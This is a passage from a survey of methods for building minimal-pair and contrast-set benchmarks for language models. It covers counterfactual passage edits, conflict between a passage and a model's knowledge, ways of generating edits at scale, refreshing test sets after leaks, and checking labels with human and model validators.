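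*Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on plot summaries, the story's setting, and how much time passes in it. None kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of an average NoCha book. The study came out in March, before the current generation of models, so its results may not apply to them.

A low score on a long book could come from its length or from the difficulty of the questions. Fiction.liveBench, which Epoch AI includes in its collection of benchmarks, separates the two by using the same questions with shorter and longer versions of a story. It has 36 questions about 30 stories, and the versions range from nearly the shortest possible text to the original, all with the key details kept. Cutting a story this way is an answer-preserving edit. If a model answers correctly for the short version but not for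 the long one, it can make the necessary inference but has trouble with the extra text. Each of the 36 questions is worth almost three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Claims can also test the understanding of a single sentence. *CxMP* uses nine grammatical constructions that carry a meaning of their own. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder than helping Lisa. Each item gives two versions of a second sentence, one stating the implication correctly and one with the roles reversed, and the model should prefer the correct one. Swapping the two names in the first sentence shows whether a model favours one of them. In a check of 896 items, the majority answer of three people matched the intended answer 96.65% of the time. GPT-5 was accurate on most constructions, but open models with 70 billion parameters did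 poorly on some. These items are weak evidence of whether a model can follow a long text, but they can show whether it misreads a particular kind of sentence.

### Passages that contradict what the model has learned

New novels are unfamiliar to models only for a short time, and most existing reading tests use Wikipedia or other sources that models have already seen. A designer can still use this material by changing the facts in it. If a passage places the Colosseum in Athens, a model can't find the expected answer by remembering where the Colosseum is.

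*LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of edit for tests with long passages. The program first checks for signs that a model is relying on memory. It flags a question if the model can answer it without the passage, fails when the question is reworded, or still gives the old answer after the question is changed to contradict the original.

The program then finds the sentences that support the answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answers the question and writes out its reasoning, which the program uses as a search query to find the most relevant parts of the passage. The program checks these parts by having the model answer the question again from them alone. Finally, a model writes several versions of these parts that contradict the original fact, and the program picks one and puts it back into the passage.

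To pick a version, the program uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It chooses the version C with the highest value of

PPL(q) − PPL(q | C)

where PPL(q) is the perplexity of the question q on its own and PPL(q | C) is its perplexity after C. Fang and colleagues interpret a high value as a strong contradiction of the model's knowledge. But the formula measures how much the rewritten text helps to predict the words of the question. A passage that is closely related to the question could do that whether or not it contradicts anything.

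The table shows the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. The "any new answer" column comes from a simpler procedure, in which a model made up a random new answer and rewrote the evidence to fit it.

| Model | No passage | Original passage | Any new answer | LastingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41% | 69% | 49% | 45% |
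| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 71% | 50% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27% | 65% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 60% | 43% | 33% |

All four models could answer many questions without the passage, so their original scores overstate how much they got from reading it. The simpler procedure also produced most of GPT-4o's loss (20 of 24 points), which suggests that changing the answer mattered more than choosing the strongest contradiction.

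Memorisation may explain only part of the loss. The program replaces only the parts of the passage that it finds, so the old fact may survive elsewhere in a long text, which would then contradict itself. Some scores also rose after the rewriting. Qwen2.5 7B went from 23% to 33% on MuSiQue, a similar set of questions. Making memory less useful should not make a question easier, so the rewriting must have had another effect, perhaps making some answers easier to find.

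### Unfamiliar facts and conflicting facts

A model may do worse on a rewritten passage because it gives an answer it has memorized, or because unfamiliar material is harder for it to process. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, designed a test that can distinguish these causes. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics. They also made ten fictitious versions of each introduction by replacing all the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones.

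The replacements follow rules that keep the text coherent. If the original reports fourteen casualties, made up of nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events stay in the same order, and the new values stay close to the old ones to avoid implausible results, such as a person living to 800. A question therefore requires the same reasoning in both versions.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious texts. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of them, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose by about 80%, from 4.3% to 7.7%. On reasoning questions whose answer had changed, its accuracy fell by 7.8 points.

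When the models got these reasoning questions wrong, they rarely gave the answer to the original question. Only 2% of Claude's wrong answers matched it, and between 1% and 3.2% of the other models' did. Familiar names and facts evidently help a model to reason about a text, but not mainly by supplying the answer, and the study doesn't establish how they help. Extra reasoning did not remove the gap for GPT-OSS 20B, which was 3 to 4 points at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

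A fully fictitious text usually cannot contradict what a model knows, because the model has learned nothing about the invented people. A partly fictitious text can, for example by keeping Neil Armstrong's name but changing his birthplace. When Tighidet and colleagues varied the share of replaced details, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered as more were replaced. Conflict therefore seems to cause difficulty beyond that of unfamiliar material. Designers should change a few facts about things the model knows if they want to measure conflict, and replace every detail if they want to remove the influence of memory.

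*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) uses both approaches to check a method for storing passages in a model's weights. For the conflict test, it edits only facts that the model gets right without a passage. If the model can't already answer where the Colosseum is, a passage with an edited location doesn't create a conflict. The test counts an answer as coming from the passage if it matches the edited value, and from memory if it matches the original.

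The other test uses two copies of a passage that differ in one invented fact. For example, the designer of a clock tower might be Orla Venn in one copy and Tam Brisk in the other. Both copies come with the same question, "Who designed the tower?" A model can't have learned either answer in training, so it can pass the pair only by using the passage.

### When a model is right to distrust the passage

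A serious objection to conflict edits is that they can penalise a model for good judgment. If a passage says that the Colosseum is in Athens and the question is "Where is the Colosseum?", the true answer is still "Rome". A model that gives this answer may have understood the passage and concluded that it was wrong, but the test would mark the answer as an error. Training a model to do better on such a test might make it more gullible.

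The wording of the question can remove this ambiguity. If the question is "According to the passage, where is the Colosseum?", the correct answer is "Athens", and a model can give it without endorsing a falsehood. NoCha similarly has models judge whether each claim is true "based on the context provided". *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark built from full-length novels, instructs models to answer only from the excerpts they receive. However, one of its prompts also gives the novel's title, which could lead a model to use what it learned about a famous book in training.

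*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured how much the instructions affect models' answers. Five models answered questions about facts, such as who directed a film, after reading a sentence that gave a wrong answer. The table shows how often they adopted the wrong answer. The first column covers 450 questions, and the other two cover 100 each.

| Model | No instruction | Use only the document | Use your own knowledge |
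|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 100% | 70.8% |

Every model used only the document when clearly instructed to, so distrust of the source need not interfere with a reading test. The instruction to use their own knowledge, which also warned that the document might contain errors, had a very large effect on the first three models. They could report the document's contents or disregard them, depending on the task.

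These documents were single sentences, so the results don't show that models can keep to a long passage equally well. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. In a version that restated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the document on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right and 98.3% of those it had got wrong, so missing knowledge doesn't explain why it followed the document so often.

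The models adopted the wrong answer less often when they had given their own answer earlier in the same conversation. The rate was then 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. For both, it was lowest on well-known facts, at about 71%. A tester who first checks a model's knowledge should therefore ask the reading question in a new conversation.

The edits also need to be believable. One of the sentences in this study gave an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, an American senator. Llama rejected some of these claims, but this reflects their absurdity more than how well it reads. The coherence of the passage may matter too. Jeripity Venkata points out that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time in a 2021 study that swapped names in existing passages, but followed the text about 96% of the time in a 2024 study with newly written passages. Swapping a name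 can leave details that still fit the original name, and a careful reader might notice. This explanation is plausible, but the two studies used different models, and Jeripity Venkata's experiments didn't test it directly.

A question that asks what the passage says doesn't show whether a model would rely on the passage without that instruction. Someone building a system that answers questions from company documents may need to know how the model behaves in both cases. The tester can ask each question with and without "according to the passage". If a model answers from memory only when the phrase is missing, it can read the passage but doesn't always rely on it. If it answers from memory even with the phrase, it has misread the passage or failed to follow the instruction.

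*Task Matters* (2025) finds that pushing models to rely on the passage can do harm when the task calls for their own knowledge. It also finds that this knowledge can bias models acting as judges. For example, a judge trained on text that places the Colosseum in Rome might mark "Athens" wrong even when it is the gold label.

A program that compares the answer with the edited and original values avoids this bias, but it may not recognise a correct answer in different words. It may also misclassify an answer that contains both values, such as "The passage says Athens, but the Colosseum is in Rome", which is correct if the question asks what the passage says. Asking for a short answer prevents most such cases, and a model can judge the rest if people check a sample. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna to judge whether a model had repeated its earlier answer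 after a question was negated, and it agreed with people in 100 of 102 cases. That task only requires comparing two answers, so the judge's own view of the facts is less likely to affect the result.

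## Producing minimal pairs at scale

Writing one good edit takes a few minutes, but a test may need hundreds or thousands. Designers have produced them in four ways: experts edit items by hand, paid readers or crowd workers write the edits, programs apply rules to existing sentences, and language models rewrite items. Each method works only when the correct answer to the edited item can be established.

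### Experts, readers and crowd workers

Expert editing is practical for a small set. Gardner and colleagues report one to three minutes per item for most of their datasets, so 1,000 items would take 17 to 50 hours. Parsing took 15 minutes per item, which would be 250 hours for 1,000 items, partly because the annotator had to mark the new grammatical structure. These figures exclude the time the editors had already spent learning the datasets. Gardner and colleagues prefer experts to crowd workers because a dataset's creators know what it is meant to test and find this hard to explain to others.

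An average novel takes at least 8 to 10 hours to read, so reading the 67 books in NoCha, a test on whole novels, would have taken roughly 540 to 670 hours. Karpinska and colleagues avoided this by recruiting people who had already read them. These readers wrote 6 to 10 pairs of claims an hour, usually for $3 to $5 a pair, and the 1,001 pairs cost $3,330 in total. That total doesn't include the work of two team members, who each spent about 160 hours. At the readers' rate of $18 to $30 an hour, those 320 hours would have added $5,800 to $9,600. Running the commercial models on the finished test cost about $8,000 more.

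Having readers write minimal pairs about books is hard to scale up. After the first 10 to 15 pairs about a book, readers found it much harder to write meaningful ones, so a larger test needs more books. Checking the claims also requires a second reader of the same book. In *FABLES* (2024), an earlier study of book summaries, only two books had a second reader, because such readers are hard to find and expensive to hire.

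Crowd workers can edit short passages without this preparation, but they need training. For CondaQA, Ravichander and colleagues set a 12-question entrance exam, and 36 workers went on to contribute. The team gave more than 15 rounds of individual feedback over about seven months. Workers earned $8 per task, which covered one passage and produced at least 12 items (three questions for each of four versions). A task took less than half an hour on average, or at most two and a half minutes per item, about as fast as the experts. At this rate, the 1,289 passages would have cost about $10,300, before bonuses and checking.

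Checking the questions took about 49,000 answers, because five people answered every question in the development and test sets. The team generally kept an item only if at least four of the five agreed, and discarded 1,160 of the 8,400 test items, or 14%. Discarding even one item made its set of four incomplete. Only 5,608 of the remaining items belonged to complete sets, so about a third of the original 2,100 sets could no longer be used to measure contrast consistency. At that rate, a designer who needs 1,000 complete sets would need to commission about 1,500.

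The workers also chose each passage from a list of ten, which let them avoid those that were hard to edit. For example, it is difficult to reverse the negation in a passage about Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Giving workers this choice probably improved the edits, but it means the test underrepresents passages that are hard to edit.

### Rules applied to parsed sentences

A program can produce pairs without anyone judging each one if the edit itself determines the new label. Grammar suits this approach, because making a verb disagree with its subject reliably produces an error. Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024), in *RuBLiMP*, used it to make 45,000 pairs of Russian sentences, in four steps:

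1. A program extracts sentences of 6 to 50 tokens from Wikipedia, news articles and books.
2. A parser labels the grammatical form of each word and its links to other words.
3. The program searches the parsed sentences for a particular structure and applies a rule that linguists have written for it. An English equivalent would find a singular subject and make its verb plural, turning "The cat is on the mat" into "The cat are on the mat".
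4. A filter removes sentences that any of 25 language models probably saw in training. It measures how improbable each model finds the least expected words in a sentence, since a sentence from the training data is less likely to contain very surprising words.

The result is 1,000 pairs for each of 45 types of error. Twenty linguistics students checked 50 pairs of each type and judged about 94% of them to be sound. If the rest of the test is similar, roughly 2,500 of the 45,000 pairs are flawed.

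Starting from real sentences gives much more variety than filling in templates, the method used for BLiMP and EWoK. Taktasheva and colleagues compared RuBLiMP, which is built from real sentences, with the Russian part of CLAMS, an older template-based test. The CLAMS part has about 40,000 pairs but only 126 different words and punctuation marks, arranged in 70 sentence patterns, so a score on it could depend heavily on how a model handles a few words. RuBLiMP has about 86,500 different words and punctuation marks and 24,600 sentence patterns.

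Rules work less well when the label depends on meaning. LIT, a rule-based system from 2020, rewrites SNLI hypotheses with edits such as adding negation, changing the tense, and swapping subject and object. It could transform only 19.7% of SNLI items, and it relies on a grammar of English that took over 20 years to build. Its labels can also be doubtful. Petrov (2025), in *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, used LIT to generate 14,363 items. In the paper's opening example, friends are hiking up "a rocky mountain trail", and the edited hypothesis puts them on "a forest trail". The gold label is "contradiction", but a mountain trail can run through a forest, so "neutral" seems more accurate.

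### Language models as editors

A language model can attempt to edit almost any item. The usual procedure is to have it find the words that determine the answer, rewrite as few of them as possible, and state the new label. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called FIZLE. In the guided form, the first prompt contains a text, its label and an instruction to list the words responsible for the label. The second instructs the model to change a minimal set of those words so that a specified new label applies. The "naive" form skips the first step.

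Listing the words first usually kept the edits smaller but often made them less reliable at changing the label. On SNLI, GPT-4o's guided edits succeeded 67% of the time and its naive edits 79%, but the naive edits changed about 70% more of the text. A high success rate can mean that the model has stopped making minimal edits. GPT-4o-mini's naive edits succeeded on every film review, but the character changes averaged 64% of the text's length, which makes the results new reviews rather than contrast-set items.

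"Success" here means only that DistilBERT, a small classifier, changed its prediction. No person checked whether the correct answer had changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For what they call contrast sets, they told the models to keep the label the same, so those sets test robustness to rewording.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, add a loop to this procedure. In their method, iFlip, a language model edits the text and a classifier labels the result. If the classifier doesn't give the target label, the language model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, the words that most influenced it, or a written critique. The loop stops at the first success because further rounds sometimes undid a successful edit. With Llama 3.3 70B as the editor and written critiques as feedback, iFlip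 changed the classifier's prediction for 68% of SNLI items by editing the hypothesis, compared with 53% for a single naive prompt.

Much of the gain may come from repeated attempts rather than from the feedback. When the smaller OLMo2 7B edited SNLI premises, it succeeded 31% of the time with a single prompt and 51% with repeated attempts and no feedback. Pointing the model to randomly chosen words raised the success rate to 67%, higher than with any of the real feedback.

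iFlip is designed to explain classifiers and to produce training data, and its stopping rule would be harmful in a test. A good test item, such as the edited SNLI pair about the man without glasses, can catch a classifier that relies on the word "no". iFlip would treat that item as a failure and keep rewriting until the classifier gave the target label. It could also accept an edit that fools the classifier without changing the correct answer. A test designer could keep the loop but would need to replace the classifier with a more trustworthy check of the label.

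For reading tests, the model has to rewrite a passage so that it supports a different answer. *COFFEQA* (Kehelella and Dutta, 2026) does this with GPT-4o-mini in three steps. The model first classifies the original answer as a person, place, organisation, date or number, and the program drops questions with other kinds of answer. It then proposes a different answer of the same type. Finally, the model receives the question, the passage and both answers, with instructions to replace the old answer and any wording that depends on it. The new passage must "unambiguously support" the new answer, and everything else must stay the same.

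If a passage names Orla Venn as the designer of a clock tower, a model might propose Tam Brisk as the new answer and change every mention of Venn, including pronouns where necessary. This method is simple and fixes the new gold label before the rewriting starts. But it produces only one kind of edit, so it can't test event order or the scope of a negation.

Kehelella and Dutta filter out failed rewrites with a score:

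CFD = [L(A′ | Q, C′) / L(A′ | Q)] / (AA + δ)

Q is the question, C′ the new passage and A′ the new answer. L is the loss of a teacher model, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. AA measures how closely the teacher's own answer matches A′, from 0 to 1, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the loss for "Tam Brisk" is 3.0 without the passage and 0.3 with it, and the teacher answers "Tam Brisk", the score is about 0.1, which is good. If the teacher answers "Orla Venn" instead, AA is close to zero, the score is very large and the program rejects the passage.

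This filter suits Kehelella and Dutta's purpose, which is to train a small model to imitate the teacher. In a test set, it would remove bad rewrites but also good ones that the teacher misread, so the test would be too easy for the teacher and for models with similar weaknesses.

Another method makes it easier to record what each edit changes. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) have a helper model list the concepts in a question, such as the ages and genders of two job applicants, and suggest other values for each. The helper then changes or removes one concept and keeps the rest fixed. The study tests which details influence a model's answer, so it doesn't need new gold labels. A designer of contrast sets would have to add those labels, but would already have an edit type for every item.

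### Three thousand items in ninety minutes

In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (Lin, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the hypothesis of each of 1,500 SNLI items (500 per label) twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. It produced the 3,000 new items in 90 minutes, whereas a person working at three minutes per item would have needed 150 hours.

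Lin reviewed a random 10% of the items by hand, reported that they were accurate, and decided that no further checking was necessary. If a review of 300 items found no errors, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the labels were wrong. ELECTRA-small, the model Lin tested, scored 89.0% on the original test and 83.2% on the new items. Wrong labels on about 7% of the new items could explain the whole drop, but an error-free review of that size would rule this out.

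However, Lin doesn't report how many errors the review found, so we can't calculate such a limit. The sample is also too small to estimate the error rate precisely for each kind of edit. It contains about 50 items for each of the six label changes, and finding no errors in 50 items would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 6%.

A review of labels also cannot show that the items test anything difficult. Lin's prompt for turning entailments into contradictions required an "obvious" contradiction, which should reduce labelling errors but also excludes subtle cases. The items have no tags for phenomena such as negation or quantity, so it is hard to tell what the set covers.

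The table compares the costs and main weaknesses of the methods.

| Method | Example | Output | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Gardner and colleagues | Up to about 1,000 items per dataset | 17–50 hours per 1,000 items (250 for parsing) | Few people know the dataset well enough |
| Readers | Karpinska and colleagues | 1,001 pairs | $3,330, plus about 320 hours of the team's time | Each book yields few good pairs and needs a second reader |
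| Crowd workers | Ravichander and colleagues | 14,182 items | About $10,300 before bonuses and checking; seven months | Training is slow, and discarded items break up sets |
| Rules | Taktasheva and colleagues | 45,000 pairs | Expert-written rules, a parser and a check of a sample | Rules rarely determine labels that depend on meaning |
| Language model | Lin | 3,000 items | 90 minutes, plus a review of 300 items | Nobody has checked most of the labels |

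### Does the writer need to be able to solve the item?

In 2020, Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could write edits that change an item's answer. A program can paraphrase an item without working out its answer, because the answer stays the same. Changing the answer requires locating the boundary between two labels, and they argued that in most cases this takes a model that can already do the task. They recommended automating the easier edits and having people write the ones that change the answer.

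Producing an item doesn't always require the ability to solve it. RuBLiMP's rules can make a sentence ungrammatical without any model of its meaning, and a formula can supply the answer to an edited maths problem. Writing an item can also be easier than solving it, because the writer can choose the answer first. A model that puts Tam Brisk into a passage as the answer doesn't have to find him there. Adding 50 pages of unrelated text then makes the item harder to solve but no harder to write.

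The argument is also weaker now because the model that writes the items need not be the one being tested. A company can test a small, cheap model on items written by a much stronger one. The writer's strength does seem to matter. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues told models to make SNLI items harder without changing the label, DistilBERT scored 81% on GPT-4o's versions and 49% on those of the much weaker Llama 2 13B. The score on Llama's versions was probably lower because Llama often changed the correct answer by mistake, rather than because it was better at writing difficult items.

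The 2020 argument still applies to tests of the strongest models, since no stronger model is available to write the items. Suppose a model writes 1,000 items and mislabels 50 of them because it misinterprets a certain construction. A model that makes the same mistake could score 100%, while one that answers every item correctly would score 95%. People therefore have to decide the labels of such items, unless a program can calculate them.

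Subtle readings are difficult for the same reason. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on edits by OLMo2 7B and tested them on items that people had edited. For film reviews, the best set of model-written edits raised accuracy from 50% to 91%, as much as human edits did. For SNLI hypotheses, the best set raised it only from 34% to 38%, compared with 57% for human edits. Making a positive review negative mostly requires changing its opinions, whereas an SNLI editor has to work out what follows from a sentence. OLMo2 7B is small, so a stronger model would probably narrow the gap, but a designer should check that it does before relying on its edits.

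Minimal pairs are also harder to produce at scale in languages with little training data. FIZLE, iFlip and Lin's project all used English, and the translated pairs in XCOMPS contained grammatical mistakes even in Spanish and Dutch. A rule-based method needs a good parser, which many languages lack. Otherwise, native speakers have to write the pairs, which limits the size of the test. LINDSEA, for example, has 380 expert-written pairs in Indonesian and 200 in Tamil, compared with RuBLiMP's 45,000 in Russian.

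Models can still save work on tests that need human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using model-written items to find the broad areas where the tested model fails, then having people write items for those areas. These writers should not see the tested model's answers.

### Leaks and renewal

A published contrast set loses value as a test once its items enter training data, and training on similar items can weaken it too. Petrov trained ELECTRA-small on a fifth of the LIT items and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the held-out items rose from 74.9% to 90.7%, and most of the gain came from the first 1,500 training items. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell from 89.8% to 89.3%.

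Petrov concludes that the training made the model more robust, but the same rules produced the training and test items, so the model may have learned patterns specific to those rules instead. In Lin's results, ELECTRA-small improved by 7.4 points on the 3,000 Gemini items it was trained on, but by only 2.9 points on a second set from Gemini. The second figure is more informative because the first includes whatever the model memorised, but some of the 2.9-point gain could still come from learning how Gemini tends to edit.

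One defence is to keep the items private. Karpinska and colleagues withhold most of NoCha, partly for copyright reasons, and publish only a sample based on classic novels. As a result, outsiders can't check the labels or run the full test themselves. The withheld items also aren't completely private, because testing a commercial model through its developer's service sends the claims to that developer.

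Using newly published texts ensures that a model has not already read the source. Asking the questions without the book is not an adequate check for this because, as Karpinska and colleagues point out, a model could fail to answer them and still benefit from having seen the book in training. Changing the names may not hide a famous source either. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels with altered names, it recognised the originals and identified the changes.

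The team therefore keeps adding new books. At the team's rates, 15 pairs about a new book cost $45 to $75 and take about five hours of its time. But a new batch can differ in difficulty from the old one. Models did much worse on speculative fiction, for instance, so adding more fantasy novels would lower scores even if the models stayed the same. Running an older model on both batches would reveal a change in difficulty.

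The easiest way to renew a test set is to generate new items. Taktasheva and colleagues' program can draw new sentences, including from a different subject area, and repeat the filtering for the models being compared. The filter only estimates whether a sentence was in a model's training data, so some that were may get through. It also needs each model's word probabilities, so it doesn't work with many commercial models.

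Generating new items from existing rules stops a model from relying on memorised answers, but Petrov's result shows how much a model can gain from training on other items made by the same rules. A designer can check for this gain by keeping a small private set of expert edits that target the same phenomena. If a new model improves far more on the regenerated items than on the private ones, it has probably learned patterns specific to the rules, and the designer needs to write new rules.

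## Checking that the labels are right and the edits leave no clues

A wrong gold label does more damage in a contrast set than in a broad benchmark, because it makes a perfect model fail the whole set instead of a single item. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the errors are independent, a perfect model can pass only about (1 − e)^k of the sets, where k is the number of items in each set.

| Wrong labels | Ceiling for sets of two | Ceiling for sets of four |
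|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 96% |
| 2% | 96% | 92% |
| 5% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% |

If 5% of labels are wrong, a model that passes 78% of sets of four may be close to perfect. For a perfect model to pass at least 95% of these sets, the error rate would have to be about 1.3% or less.

Label errors lower the ceiling less when they fall in the same sets. An editor who misreads a passage may mislabel several versions of it, but this spoils only one set. If 5% of labels are wrong and each set has four items, the ceiling is 80% when no set contains more than one error and 95% when the errors fill whole sets.

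Checking should start with the pivots, because an editor who trusts a wrong label can carry the mistake into every edit. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, reappear in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. The same happens with images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as the original's.

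### Independent answers and an agreement threshold

The basic check is to have several people who did not write an item answer it without seeing the gold label. One person is not enough. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual raters agreed with BLiMP's labels in 88.6% of their judgments, but the majority of 20 raters agreed on 96.4% of the pairs. Most of the individual disagreements therefore came from slips or differences of taste rather than bad labels.

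The designer then has to decide how many people must agree on a label. For CondaQA, the test of negation, Ravichander and colleagues generally required four out of five people to agree. This rule removed most of the questions whose correct answer was "don't know", so the team checked those by hand and restored the good ones. Any threshold can remove one kind of item more than others, so counting the losses for each edit type is worthwhile.

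A strict threshold also removes good items by chance. Suppose every item is sound and each person answers correctly 92% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that requires at least four out of five people to be right would discard about 5% of the items and leave only 80% of the sets of four complete. A simple majority rule would keep more than 99% of the items, but it would let more bad labels through on a real test. A compromise is to collect extra answers for items that just miss the threshold.

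Popa and colleagues had 50 to 56 native speakers judge each of their hand-written Romanian grammar pairs. A majority chose the intended sentence in 487 of the 488 pairs in which the other sentence was meant to be ungrammatical. Two or three people judged each of 6,000 more pairs, written with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, and the team kept the 5,942 on which all the judges agreed. The judges could also answer that both sentences were correct or that neither was, and a forced choice between the two would not have revealed such pairs.

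### Can a model replace the judges?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so designers may want a language model to check the labels instead. Tang and Qu (2026) tested this in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, using two sets of grammar pairs for which every human judgment is public. About 20 people judged each of 348 BLiMP pairs, and 12 native speakers judged each of 1,693 Quebec French pairs.

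Tang and Qu looked for disputed pairs, in which at most half of the judges chose the sentence labelled acceptable. They found 19 in BLiMP (5.5%) and 112 in French (6.6%). A disputed label may be correct, since the judges may speak different dialects, but a validator should still catch it.

Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) checked every pair in two ways. In the forced-choice method, each model chose the better sentence, and a pair was suspect if the model chose the wrong one. In the rating method, each model rated the two sentences separately from 1 to 5, and a pair was suspect if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. For comparison, Tang and Qu also used one, three or five randomly drawn human judges as validators. They scored every validator against the remaining judges. The table gives the results for BLiMP.

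| Validator | Agreement with the remaining judges | Disputed pairs caught | Flagged pairs that were disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Majority of three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Single models, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| Single models, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |
| Majority of the three models, forced choice | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |

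The forced-choice models agreed with people more often than a panel of five people did, but they missed at least 80% of the disputed pairs. Their high agreement means little, because a program that accepted every label would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of the pairs and catch no disputed ones. The rating method caught about as many disputed pairs as one person did, but most of its flags were false alarms.

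On a measure that combines the last two columns, the best model scored 0.254, one person scored 0.239 and three people scored 0.331. With only 19 disputed pairs, the difference between the model and three people could easily be due to chance. In French, the forced-choice models did better and caught 38 to 46% of the disputed pairs, compared with 50% for one person.

Tang and Qu also tested whether the validators' mistakes favour the models being tested. They chose Gemini's ratings as the main filter, then scored ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on both sets of pairs. Among pairs whose labels people supported, the ten models scored 18.9 points lower on those the filter flagged than on those it accepted (95% confidence interval 15.8 to 22.1). The gap was in the same direction for all 70 combinations of a tested model and a validator. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the average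 score by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random.

One French pair shows how this happens. Both sentences say that a painter makes good use of oil, acrylic and watercolour, but one calls them "matériaux" and the other "médiums". The label marks "matériaux" as the better choice, and 92% of the native speakers agreed. All seven validators flagged the pair, and eight of the ten tested models got it wrong. Deleting the pair would remove a real failure from the test. Tang and Qu suggest that validators and tested models share such preferences because they learned from similar text, but did not test this explanation.

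People also tend to flag hard pairs. In a follow-up comparison, the gap was 13.7 points for pairs flagged by one person, 21.7 for pairs flagged by a majority of three, and 19.5 for the main filter. That filter therefore removes harder pairs than one person would, but not clearly harder than three people would. The gap for forced-choice models was larger, at 27 to 30 points.

At most two of the 45 pairs among the ten models changed places in the ranking, whether people or a model did the filtering. Using a model as a validator would therefore have little effect on a ranking of similar models, but it would underestimate how often models fail.

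Tang and Qu repeated the experiment on 756 Dutch pairs, with the prompts, filter and criteria fixed in advance. The flagged pairs that people supported were again harder, by 13.4 points (interval 5.4 to 21.1), and filtering raised scores by 1.6 points more than random removal did. The evidence that models' flags are worse than human ones was weaker here. Only one of the seven validators had a clearly larger gap than a single human rater, and filtering by model gave almost the same average score as filtering by people.

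The study covers only grammar and fairly small open models, so it doesn't show how large the bias would be for reading or reasoning items, or for the strongest models. It also doesn't test edits meant to change an answer.

### Models as judges of changed labels

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, studied model judges on edits of that kind. Five open models, ranging from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3 70B, edited news items, film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label would apply. Fifteen models judged the edited items, and 90 native English speakers judged samples of 45. The team compared label flip rates, counting a flip whenever the judge chose a label other than the original.

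The judges that most often came close to the human flip rate were from a different model family than the editor and had not been fine-tuned on the dataset. Fine-tuned judges were among the worst, although they were generally the most accurate on the original items. They had probably learned the dataset's artifacts, which a small edit leaves in place. Even the best judge was off from the human flip rate by 22.78 points on average. The judges found fewer flips than people did on SNLI and usually found more on film reviews.

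However, the human answers are an imperfect standard. Participants judged that every sampled SNLI edit by every model had changed the label, which is hard to believe of edits by a 7-billion-parameter model. The team suspects that inserted keywords swayed the participants. In one news item, an editor tried to turn a baseball report into business news by having the pitcher strike out 14 "deals" in 8 1/3 "quarters". Such an item has no clear label and should be deleted.

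Agreement between the participants was also only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 22.78 points therefore include both the judges' errors and the participants'. The sample sizes are unclear, because 90 people with 15 items each would give 1,350 answers, but two answers for every sampled item would require 2,700.

Flip rates are also an imprecise check on a contrast set. Two judges can report the same rate but disagree about which items flipped. An SNLI edit meant to produce a contradiction counts as a flip even if the result is neutral and the new gold label is therefore wrong. So a validator should choose a label for each item, and the designer should compare that label with the intended one.

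Both studies support using models to sort items for human review rather than to decide which ones to keep. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. People also need to check some of the accepted items, because most of the disputed labels in the forced-choice tests remained among them.

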